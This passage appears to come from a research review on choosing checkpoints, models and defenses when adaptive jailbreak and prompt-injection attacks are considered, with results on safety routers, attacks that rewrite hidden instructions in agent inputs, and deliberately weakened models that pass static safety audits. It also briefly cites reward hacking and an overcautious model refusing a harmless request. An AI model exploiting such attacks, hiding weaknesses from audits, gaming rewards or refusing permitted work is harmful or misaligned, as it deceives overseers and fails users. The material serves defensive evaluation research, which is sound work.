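*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) chooses a checkpoint using only the training logs. For each checkpoint, it takes the questions from the last 100 training steps and ranks them by the model's uncertainty, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answers. It then averages the reward on the most uncertain few percent and chooses the checkpoint with the highest average.

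One study trained three models of up to 1 billion parameters on math problems and compared five selection rules in 36 combinations of model, training data and test. Its proposed rule was best or tied for best in 20 of them. Choosing by reward on held-out questions was never best in the 12 combinations that used one of the training sets.

The advantage may be smaller than this suggests. Nguyen and colleagues chose the percentage of questions to keep by accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four tests. Many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. More importantly, a math answer can be checked, so a high reward usually means the model solved the problem. With a learned reward model, the same rule would average scores that might be wrong and could favor a checkpoint that had learned to exploit those errors on difficult prompts.

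### Over-optimization is not the same as vulnerability to attack

The main experiments behind these three stopping rules measured quality, signs of reward hacking or math accuracy. They did not include jailbreak attacks designed against the selected models. One of Miao and colleagues' test sets contains some adversarial prompts, but they used it to see which responses GPT-4 preferred, not to measure an attack success rate.

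There also seems to be little or no direct evidence on whether checkpoints chosen by proxy reward or helpfulness are easier to jailbreak than other checkpoints from the same run. The curves above don't provide it, because they show what happens when training finds responses that the reward model overrates, whereas an attacker looks for prompts that make the finished policy misbehave. Even a rule that always picked the checkpoint with the highest gold reward would be selecting on clean data if the gold scores came from ordinary prompts.

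Quality and robustness could even move in opposite directions. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, a model trained against an ordinary reward model refused to explain how to put out food for wild deer and repeatedly advised the user to seek help. Its answer was clearly worse than the starting model's, but a model that refuses so readily might be harder to jailbreak. Training that rewards helpfulness could instead improve ordinary answers while bringing disguised harmful requests closer to the threshold for compliance, as in the earlier model of steering.

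Researchers could save checkpoints from one RLHF run at several KL distances and measure each checkpoint's proxy reward, gold reward and attack success rate. Repeating this with different KL penalty weights (λ) would show whether a penalty that preserves quality also preserves robustness.

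## Comparing methods on ordinary benchmarks and fixed attacks

Developers often pick a method from a published comparison instead of tuning one themselves. Each method has usually been tuned already by its own selection rule, so a difference in results may partly reflect the rules rather than the methods. An early checkpoint of TRADES, for example, seemed to beat standard adversarial training mainly because the standard networks had trained for too long. The choice of method also affects more people than one team's choice of checkpoint, because many developers may adopt the winner of a well-known benchmark, along with any weakness that the benchmark doesn't test.

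Whole methods can also differ more in robustness than neighboring checkpoints do, so a good or bad choice between them matters more.

Safety benchmarks often include attacks, but these are usually fixed and don't change with the defense being tested. A method can therefore rank first without being tested against an adaptive attack.

### The best single model, with and without hindsight

A company that runs several language models can use a router, a program that reads each request and picks a model to answer it. A safety router tries to pick a model that will respond safely. It is only worth using if it does better than sending every request to one good model, so the result of evaluating a router depends on which model is the baseline.

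Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, point out that a major routing benchmark uses the single model with the best results on the test data. A developer choosing a model in advance would not have those results and could only pick the one that did best on the training data.

Bhatti and Vaddina compared these two baselines on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark with responses from 44 models. A response counted as harmful if either of two automated judges marked it so. The requests fall into seven categories, and they held out whole categories from the training data for testing. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over 200 random draws of models for the smaller pools.

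| Models available | Best single model in hindsight | Best single model on training data | Router | Gap between the single models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 9.7 points |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 11.3 points |

With five models, the router gave about twice as many harmful responses as the hindsight baseline, but fewer than the model a developer would actually have picked. Little of that advantage came from matching models to requests, because in most cases the router sent every test request to the one model that the training data favored. The comparison was therefore mainly between two ways of choosing a single model.

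The hindsight rule scores 0.0% in the last row, although even the safest of the 44 models responded harmfully to 3.3% of the 393 requests. This is possible because the rule could pick a different model for each held-out group of categories, and for every group at least one of the 44 gave no harmful responses.

Bhatti and Vaddina then split the same requests at random, so every category could appear in the training data. Compared with the matching run that held out whole categories, the gap between the two baselines shrank from 4.5 to 0.3 points with two models and from 11.3 to 3.0 points with 44.

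The gap under random splits is mostly the optimizer's curse, since the model that scores best in hindsight was partly lucky on the test requests. Holding out categories adds a real loss, because the safest model on one set of categories may not be the safest on another. This extra loss comes from distribution shift rather than from an attack, since both experiments used the same models and requests, and nobody rewrote a request to get past a particular model. An attacker who targeted the chosen model might do much more damage, but an attack that weakened all 44 models equally would leave their order unchanged and add nothing to the gap.

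The size of the shift effect depends heavily on the data. With pools of two models, removing 100 copyright requests cut the difference between held-out categories and random splits from 4.1 points to 1.1. On six other safety datasets, the gap was below one point when whole groups were held out. In the routing benchmark's own data, choosing in hindsight from the full pool of 20 models made no difference. A hindsight baseline is therefore most misleading when the deployed system will face new kinds of requests, as a safety router probably will.

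The results also depend on the judge. With all 44 models, the 11.3-point gap fell to 1.2 points when only one of the two judges decided which responses were harmful. Switching to the other judge changed which model came out safest, although the two judges ranked the models in a broadly similar order.

Ranking models by harm rate alone can also hide overrefusal. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A developer who chose it on safety scores alone might then need to correct its overrefusal, for example by steering, and steering can make a model easier to attack.

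### One comparison under three checkpoint rules

The ranking of methods trained on the same data can change with the rule researchers use to pick each method's checkpoint. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures this effect in reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, without attacks. It compares four ways of choosing where to branch a partly written solution so that training can compare several continuations from the same point. Two are based on existing methods, and two new ones branch where the model's expected answer changes most. Testing each on three language models and two subjects took 24 training runs.

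The main results use the checkpoint with the highest average score across a run's benchmarks. An appendix reports them under two other rules. One picks the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so a method's math scores can come from three different checkpoints. The other compares all methods after the same amount of training.

The largest leads held under every rule. One of the new methods always had the highest average math score on all three language models. On OLMo-3-7B, it scored 23.3% under the main rule, and the next-best method scored 20.7%. Several leads of less than a point did not hold under every rule. In programming on Qwen3-4B, a new method scored 32.2% under the main rule and an older one scored 31.7%, but the older one was ahead when the two were compared after equal amounts of training.

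Going by the published averages, a run scores about 1.3 points higher at its best-average checkpoint than at the fixed training budget. If two teams had used different rules to choose checkpoints, equally good methods could have appeared 1.3 points apart. That gap is larger than the new methods' lead on Qwen3-4B in either subject. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* avoids this problem by applying each rule to all the methods, but it reports that most papers in the field don't state their rule.

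Picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than using the fixed budget, added 1.98 points to the older methods and 1.71 to the new ones, so checkpoint selection did not create the new methods' lead.

### A weakened model with the same test results

Jiang and colleagues made deliberately weakened models that pass ordinary audits. They trained copies of three small language models to keep refusing harmful requests except after a small push on the activations in a middle layer. From the checkpoints that still refused ordinary harmful requests, they selected the one on which the push had the most effect compared with the original model.

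They then tested the originals and the weakened copies in two ways. The static test used plain harmful requests. In the active test, they searched for the most effective push of limited size at the same layer, without using the push from training. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Plain requests, original | Plain requests, weakened | Active test, original | Active test, weakened |
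|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

A developer choosing by the static test would have had no preference between the original Gemma and its weakened copy, and would have picked the weakened copy for each of the other two models. Adding fixed jailbreaks wouldn't have reliably corrected the choice, because the weakened Llama was easier to jailbreak than the original but the weakened Gemma was harder. A classifier that checked the models' activations for signs of unsafe behavior also gave the originals and copies nearly identical scores.

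The active test needs access to a model's internals, which outside users of a commercial chatbot don't have. On Llama, though, an optimized attack using only text could also exploit the weakness. It succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the weakened copy, compared with 16% against the original.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their active tests on four released models with safety training and found no large weakness of this kind. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push of the same size.

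### Whether adaptive attacks change the ranking

Testing with fixed attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. For one defense, the attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under an adaptive attack.

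These results show a large change in level, but selection depends on how the defenses rank. If every defense went from about 2% to about 95%, the choice between them would make almost no difference. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original tests, which varied, and warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable between defenses, so their study can't show whether the ranking changed. It is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on any of these defenses at all.

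To compare rankings, researchers have to run the same fixed and adaptive attacks on every defense. Two studies did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defenses and an undefended model. For each, they recorded the success rate of the most successful fixed attack and of the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Among the defenses that did best on fixed attacks, the adaptive rate was as high as 50.0%, worse than the average, which suggests that the ranking of defenses changed somewhat under adaptive attacks.

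The evidence is weak, however. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, all chosen from cases known to be vulnerable. That selection probably exaggerates the rise. With 40 cases, a 50% rate has a standard error of about eight points, so it can't be reliably distinguished from 41.8%.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer change in the ranking of the defenses. It tested ten defenses on five language models, using an automated attacker that revises its hidden text over six rounds and sees only how often each version succeeds. The table gives the reported attack success rates for four of the defenses on GPT-4o-mini.

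| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

A developer who chose by the fixed attack would pick PIGuard, which falls to third place under the adaptive one. The adaptive attack succeeds 28.0% of the time against PIGuard, 21.6 points more than the 6.4% against DRIFT, the best of the four. Picking one of the four at random would give an average success rate of 20.8%, so choosing by the fixed attack was worse than choosing at random. Part of the ranking held under both attacks, with DRIFT ahead of ProtectAI and DataFilter last. Four defenses on one model are too few to estimate how large the gap typically is.

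The ranking also depended on the language model. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.6% of the time against PIGuard and 9.0% against DRIFT, so PIGuard stayed ahead, as it had been on the fixed attack. On Claude-Haiku-4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, which left almost no room for one defense to outperform another.

How the defenses work helps explain the change on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter are filters that look for text resembling an injected instruction. They can score well on a fixed attack by recognizing familiar text, but an adaptive attacker can change the text. DRIFT mainly restricts which actions the agent may take, based on what the user asked for, and this restriction can still apply after the wording changes.

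The filters also did worse when users left more decisions to outside material. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user asked the agent to do something like complete every task on an online to-do list. The attack's success rate never exceeded 11% for any type of task against DRIFT, Progent and ROPE, three defenses that restrict actions. A benchmark of mostly fully specified tasks would therefore overstate how well filters work for many real uses.

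PIGuard's performance on ordinary tasks could have led developers to avoid it. Ma and colleagues found that it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every language model. Progent reduced that share by at most seven points. It also kept the fixed attack's success rate low on GPT-4o-mini, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it only 7.7% of the time. A developer who considered both ordinary tasks and fixed attacks might well have chosen Progent, and the adaptive attack's success rate would have been only 1.3 points higher than with DRIFT.

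All of these defenses reduced performance on ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at that score would have a reason to use no defense, even though the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without one. Choosing on security alone would favor CaMeL, another defense that restricts what untrusted text can make an agent do. It was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced ordinary performance more than any other on four of the five models.

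A single adaptive attack isn't enough to establish the ranking either. In Ma and colleagues' results on GPT-4o-mini, ProtectAI held up better than PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues found the reverse, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time against PIGuard and over 90% of the time against ProtectAI. Their agent ran on a different language model, and their attacker could see the filter's confidence score as well as the outcome. A developer choosing between the two filters would therefore pick a different one depending on which study they used.

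## Selection protocols that include attacks

A developer who wants selection to account for robustness has to attack the candidates before choosing one. Rice and colleagues used attacked held-out images to decide when to stop adversarial training. The same approach can work for choosing steering coefficients, reward models and whole methods, but the developer has to decide how to weigh the attack results against clean scores, which attacks to use and how many prompts to test.

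### Three selection rules

Let C be a candidate's clean score and A₁, …, A_J its scores under J attacks, where higher is better. Let U be its usefulness, such as the share of harmless requests it answers, and S its attack success rate. A developer could choose the candidate with:

- the best average, (1 − w)·C + w·Ā, where Ā is the mean of the attacked scores and w is the weight on them
- the best worst case, min(C, A₁, …, A_J)
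- the highest U among candidates with S ≤ S₀ + m, where S₀ is the unmodified model's attack success rate and m is a margin set in advance.

The three invented candidates in the first section scored 92, 91 and 90 on clean data and 40, 60 and 70 under attack. The worst-case rule picks the third, most robust candidate, and so does the average rule if w is above about 9%. The third candidate's attack success rate is 30%. If the unmodified model scores 75 under attack, its rate is 25%, so the third candidate just qualifies under a margin of five points. Under a margin of three, no candidate qualifies and the developer keeps the unmodified model.

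Averaging the clean and attack scores lets a large gain on clean data offset a large loss under attack. The worst-case rule uses only the lowest score. A classifier's robust accuracy is almost always below its clean accuracy, so in adversarial training this rule usually ignores clean accuracy. The margin rule protects only the unmodified model's level of safety, which may be poor.

### The price of robustness

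In the earlier threshold model, harmfulness scores averaged 3 for plain harmful requests, 0.5 for attacked ones and 0 for suspicious-looking harmless ones, and the clean rule chose a steering strength of *a* = 1.5. With attacked requests in place of plain harmful ones, the rule maximizes

Φ(a) − Φ(a − 0.5),

which peaks at *a* = 0.25. The table compares this choice with the results of other rules.

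| Rule | *a* | Harmless requests answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Attacked harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 30.9% |
| Clean rule | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 84.1% |
| Equal average of clean and attacked rules | 1.19 | 88.4% | 3.5% | 75.6% |
| Attacked rule | 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.3% | 40.1% |
| Margin of 5 points | 0.14 | 55.5% | 0.2% | 35.9% |

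Moving from the clean rule to the attacked rule cuts compliance with attacked requests from 84% to 40%, but also cuts compliance with harmless requests from 93% to 60%. It also removes most of the benefit of steering. The attacked rule's score is 19.7 points at *a* = 0.25 and 19.1 with no steering, a difference too small for most tests to detect.

Averaging the clean and attacked scores helps surprisingly little. Weakening the steering from 1.5 to 0.25 lowers the clean score by 27 points and raises the attacked score by only 10.5, so strong steering still has the higher average. A developer could add attacks to the validation set this way and still ship a model that answers three-quarters of attacked requests.

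The attacked rule can also fail if the attack is very strong. Suppose attacked requests average −0.5 and so look less harmful than the suspicious-looking harmless ones. Then Φ(*a*) − Φ(*a* + 0.5) is negative at every strength and gets closest to zero when the model answers everything or refuses everything. The margin rule still gives a sensible value, *a* = 0.15, because it compares each candidate with the unmodified model under the same attack.

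These rules leave the model overcautious. Under the margin rule, it still refuses about 45% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests, even though the purpose of steering was to reduce those refusals. Requiring a minimum rate of compliance with harmless requests would reveal this problem but not solve it, because no value of *a* in this model gives both high usefulness and low attack success. The developer would need a different kind of candidate, such as a repaired steering vector.

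### A full protocol

The following protocol uses the margin rule, though it would also work with the others.

1. List the candidates in advance, including the unmodified model. Write down the selection rule, the margin and how much effort each attack may use.
2. Divide the attacks into three groups by family, for tuning, selection and final testing. A family contains attacks that work in a similar way, such as role-play templates or optimized suffixes. Use different harmful requests in each group as well.
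3. Build and tune the candidates using only the first group of attacks.
4. Score every candidate on ordinary tasks, suspicious-looking harmless requests, plain harmful requests and the second group of attacks. Apply the rule and keep the best few as finalists, along with the unmodified model.
5. Attack each finalist adaptively with equal effort. Try every successful attack on the other finalists too, then apply the rule again using each finalist's highest attack success rate.
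6. Run the third group of attacks once, on the winner and the unmodified model. If the winner exceeds the margin, keep the unmodified model or start again with new test attacks.
7. Publish every candidate's clean and attacked scores, including those of the rejected candidates.

Including the unmodified model in the comparison lets the developer conclude that no version of the intervention is worth using, which Goyal and Daumé III could not have concluded from their search.

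The fifth step corrects for an attacker who happens to do better against one finalist than another. If an attack built for the first finalist also works on the second, the second finalist's score should reflect it, even if the attacker missed that weakness when targeting the second one directly.

The last step lets readers apply their own selection rule. A company with a separate filter for harmful requests might accept a larger margin than one without. If the developer publishes only the selected version's scores, readers can't tell how much robustness a slightly less useful version would have offered.

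Researchers in other fields already use parts of this protocol. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings. It simulates eight kinds of sensor fault for scoring and keeps seven related but separate kinds for methods that train on faults. It also compares every modified model with an unmodified one of the same architecture.

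Limits on the use of test data are another precedent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each algorithm to 20 evaluations on validation data from the test domain, one for each hyperparameter setting. They trained every model for a fixed number of steps, so nobody could use extra evaluations to choose a checkpoint. They also mention a differential privacy technique that adds random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to overfit data that developers reuse.

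### How many prompts the choice needs

Suppose two candidates have true attack success rates of 10% and 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.10 · 0.90 + 0.15 · 0.85] / 0.05² ≈ 680

independent prompts per candidate. Telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

Testing both candidates on the same prompts can reduce this number, because the comparison depends only on prompts where the results differ. If an attack succeeds against just one of the two candidates on 9% of prompts, about 280 shared prompts are enough to detect the five-point difference. Candidates with neighboring coefficients or checkpoints often respond alike, so this design should help most when comparing them.

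The margin rule needs its own sample-size calculation, because a small test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that a candidate is within the margin. If a candidate and the unmodified model both have a true rate of 10%, it takes about 450 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the candidate is less than five points worse. A two-point margin takes about 2,800 per model.

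Most attacked prompts are not independent, because many of them share a jailbreak text. This reduces the effective sample size to roughly

N / (1 + (b − 1)·r),

where N is the number of prompts, b is the number of requests per jailbreak text and r is the correlation between results for the same text. Even if r is only 0.1, Goyal and Daumé III's 2,500 prompts, which share 25 texts, are worth about 230 independent ones. Using 500 texts with five requests each would raise that to almost 1,800 without increasing the number of prompts. (The formula ignores the smaller correlation between different attacks on the same request.)

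A single response per prompt can also be misleading. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that for nearly one prompt in five, harmfulness scores over ten responses ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. One response per prompt is enough to estimate an average attack success rate if there are many prompts. But a developer who wants to know whether an attacker can succeed within ten tries has to sample ten responses per prompt, because two candidates with the same average can differ on that measure.

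Judge errors make the differences between candidates look smaller. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. True harmful-answer rates of 10% and 15% then appear as 12.5% and 16.3%, and detecting the difference takes about 1,370 prompts per candidate instead of 680. If the judge makes more mistakes on one candidate's style of answer, the candidates' ranking may even be reversed, and testing more prompts won't fix that. Developers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each finalist by hand.

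Because of these requirements, attacking every candidate thoroughly takes a lot of compute. With 20 candidates, 680 prompts and 20 attempts per prompt, the developer would have to generate 272,000 responses. Running the same attack on only three finalists and the unmodified model takes 54,400 responses. A first round with one attempt on each of 100 prompts adds 2,000 responses for the 20 candidates, but an attack success rate near 10% would have a standard error of three percentage points. The first round can remove clearly fragile candidates, though it may discard the best one if several are close.

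### What happens when the rule changes

Several studies have changed the validation data or the selection rule while keeping the candidates the same. None of them involves jailbreaks, but they show how much the rule can matter.

Windmann and colleagues tuned seven methods for making forecasting models more robust, using four datasets for each method and trying up to 40 settings in each of the 28 searches. Their standard rule chose the setting with the lowest error on clean validation data, and an alternative rule chose the one with the lowest error under the worst kind of sensor fault. The two rules chose different settings in 18 of the 28 searches.

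They measured sensitivity to faults as a model's error under its worst fault divided by its clean error, and compared this ratio for models with and without each method. For the three methods they tracked most closely, the effect had the same direction under both rules in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the effect was close to zero under both. The choice of rule would therefore usually not have changed the conclusion about whether a method helps.

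The selection rule could matter more for a developer tuning one method. Training on simulated faults lowered the error ratio on the air pollution data by 0.039 when selection used clean validation data and by 0.090 when it used faulty data. Without any robustness method, the ratio averaged about 1.38 for the same five architectures. Selecting on faulty data did not raise average clean error on any dataset. But the validation faults were apparently the same kinds later used for scoring, so the result doesn't show how well this rule would work against new kinds of faults.

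The same study also has enough data to calculate how much is lost by choosing among seven forecasting models by clean error. The table gives each model's mean squared error under the fault that raises its error most, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Model with lowest clean error | Best of the seven under faults | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.446 |
| Wind turbine | 0.397 | 0.368 | 0.435 |
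| Electricity transformer | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.639 |
| Road traffic | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.961 |

The model with the lowest clean error beat the average model on every dataset and came within 8% of the best. Clean error was a useful guide here, as it often is for natural shifts. These figures come from test data and slightly favor the model that was best in hindsight.

Even this small trade-off depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, the model with the lowest clean error on the traffic data also had the lowest error under faults. A developer who validates only with extreme attacks may similarly pick a model that does worse against the milder attacks it mostly faces.

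*Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) tested a rule for choosing between medical prediction models. Every candidate is scored on many copies of the validation set, each with random noise added to the patients' data. The rule selects the candidate with the highest summary score, such as the 25th percentile of its results. This falls between the average and worst-case rules, because a candidate has to do well on most of the noisy copies but one terrible result doesn't eliminate it.

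On cervical cancer data, they measured how well the chosen model identified patients when a clinic could treat only 10% of them. Noisy validation picked the better model 60.0% of the time and ordinary validation 26.7%, with ties in the rest. On breast cancer data, the figures were 52.0% and 20.0%, but the two kinds of validation did equally well when the clinic could treat half of the patients or more.

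This evidence is weaker than it looks. The cervical cancer percentages suggest 18 wins to 8 in 30 repetitions, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The figures for each dataset also come from the noise level that gave the new rule its biggest advantage. On one measure, that level for the cervical cancer data was a standard deviation of one millionth. Noise that small should hardly affect the models' predictions, so robustness to noise may not explain the advantage. Random noise is also much easier to withstand than an attacker who searches for a model's weaknesses.

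Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz provide a warning against assuming that unfamiliar validation data are always better. They compared nine training algorithms on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, with one domain reserved for testing. For every algorithm, they chose between 20 settings by each of three rules:

- accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which is the clean rule
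- average accuracy on training domains left out in turn
- accuracy on validation images from the test domain itself.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare algorithms, because a developer wouldn't normally have data from the test domain. With ordinary training, the three rules gave average test accuracies of 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9%. The order was the same in a later version of the study with 14 algorithms.

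Most of the loss from leaving out domains came from Colored MNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits in which the relationship between image and label changes between domains. Accuracy on this dataset fell from 52.0% under the clean rule to 34.2% when domains were left out. Without it, the average gap between the two rules shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Leaving out domains also takes more computation, because the developer must train a separate model for each domain left out.

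Colored MNIST also shows how the clean rule can hide a useful method. Invariant risk minimization, an algorithm designed to ignore features whose meaning changes between domains, reached 51.8% under the clean rule, no better than ordinary training. Under the oracle rule it reached 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Its search had therefore produced more robust models, but they were not selected under the clean rule. This is an extreme case, since the two algorithms differed by less than a point under the oracle rule when averaged across all seven datasets.

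### Will new attacks rank the candidates the same way?

Attacked validation data are useful only if they predict results under attacks the developer hasn't seen. The earlier formula for the expected result of selection also applies here, with ρ as the correlation between the candidates' scores under the validation attack and under a new one. At a ρ of 0.5, the developer can expect half the possible gain. A validation attack that is far from perfect can therefore still improve the choice, as long as scores under it predict results under new attacks better than clean scores do.

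Tuning can reduce that correlation. If a developer keeps adjusting candidates until they resist the validation attack, some will succeed by recognizing its wording, and their scores will no longer predict much about other attacks, so it helps to use separate attack families for tuning and selection. Holding out only individual prompts would not reveal the problem, because a filter that has learned one jailbreak template will also recognize it in front of a new request. In the safety routing study, holding out whole categories of requests exposed differences that a random split mostly hid.

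Some defenses seem to transfer well between families. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defense that changes the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Researchers trained it with different kinds of harmful examples:

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Benign prompts passed | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
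| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Optimized jailbreaks | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Even the version trained without jailbreaks rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. A developer who chose by the share of benign prompts passed would pick that version, at a selection cost of only 1.9 points. The choice between candidates matters little when all of them are this robust to the attacks in use.

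*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its detector looks for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn from both training and validation, then tested the detector on that family. It caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the four families may resemble one another, and an attacker who targets this detector might find an attack that belongs to none of them.

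The choice of families can matter more for other defenses. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trains models to recognize the basic operations that attackers use to disguise requests, drawing these operations from different combinations of two or three attack methods. Training on operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack was especially effective against unfamiliar attacks, while operations from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. The number of families in a validation set may therefore be a poor measure of how well it covers future attacks.

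All three results concern defenses trained on some attacks and tested on others. They don't directly measure whether candidates rank in the same order under different attacks. The order did change for the prompt injection defenses described earlier, where PIGuard was the best of four under a fixed attack and third under an adaptive one.

### When covering some weaknesses exposes others

Partial coverage can even do harm. In Alavi's study of shortcuts, researchers edit training images to stop a model from relying on features such as the background. A program called a validator checks whether each edit has left the main object unchanged. If the edits cover every shortcut, the model has to use the object itself.

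In one experiment, a classifier of cats and dogs could use eight artificial shortcuts, and the edits covered only four. The researchers tested images in which the four covered shortcuts still indicated the right answer but at least one of the others indicated the wrong one. Accuracy on these images was 42.4 points lower than before the edits, because the original model had used the covered shortcuts to offset the misleading ones and the edited model could no longer do so.

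A similar effect might occur when a developer chooses a defense by testing against only a few attack families. The defense that best resists those attacks could rely more on features that another attack can exploit. Alavi's theory offers some reassurance, because covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, though it can lower accuracy on groups that were doing better before. Reporting results separately for each attack family would reveal such losses, which an average or a single worst-case score can hide.

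Alavi also measured the effect of mistakes by the validator. In a bird classification task, edits that covered one shortcut, the background, but not the other, a watermark, gave 93.4% accuracy on the worst-affected group. That accuracy fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits the validator accepted had wrongly changed the bird itself. The effect was much smaller when the edits covered both shortcuts.

Auditing a sample of the accepted edits caught the problem, and the full method reached 98.2% on the worst-affected group with the audit, compared with 85.6% without it. These errors entered training, where the model can learn from them. An error in an attacked validation set should usually do less damage, because it can only affect which candidate the developer picks. Checking that attacked prompts remain harmful is still worthwhile, because an attack can garble a request so badly that no useful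 answer to it would be dangerous. A rule that penalized the model for answering such prompts would favor overcautious candidates.

### Cheaper substitutes for attacks

A developer can calculate a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction without running any attacks. In Li and colleagues' regressions, this overlap often predicted how much the vector would weaken a model's safety. With a correlation of magnitude 0.93, which was typical in that study, choosing the vector with the least harmful overlap would achieve about 93% of the possible gain in robustness.

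Measuring a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction could help a developer discard bad vectors early, but it can't determine the coefficient, because multiplying a vector by 0.5 or 4 doesn't change its angle to the refusal direction. The developer could multiply the overlap by the coefficient to predict the damage, but the prediction would always be lowest for the weakest steering and wouldn't show how much damage is acceptable. The overlap also becomes less informative once developers optimize against it. When Li and colleagues removed it entirely, most of the damage usually remained.

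Another approach predicts a candidate's attack success rate from its responses to a small set of prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) represents each model by these responses, so that models with similar responses are close together, and predicts the candidate's rate from models whose rates are known. With enough of these models and under certain assumptions, the prediction is provably better than the candidate's measured rate on the same prompts.

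The method is designed for a population of models. Choosing between coefficients is harder because neighboring candidates may give nearly the same responses to most of the prompts but differ by several points under attack. The known models' scores also come from particular attacks, so the prediction may not hold for a different one.

Testing on held-out attack families takes more resources than either substitute, but it measures the behavior the developer cares about. A developer with hundreds of vectors could use the overlap to narrow them to 20, attacks from the selection group to narrow those to three, and adaptive attacks to choose the final one. Including a few randomly chosen vectors at each stage would help show whether the earlier test was discarding robust ones.

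### Release decisions at AI companies

AI companies' safety documents assess whether new models are safe enough to release. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In its 2026 *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model reached the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability and that OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result.

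These are judgments about one model and its safeguards, whereas selection cost depends on how that model compares with the other candidates. A release threshold can stop a company from shipping a model that is too dangerous, but two checkpoints could both pass even if one is much easier to jailbreak. Outside readers would need attack results for the rejected candidates as well as the released one to calculate the selection cost. A company worried about helping attackers could publish only the success rates and keep the attack prompts private.
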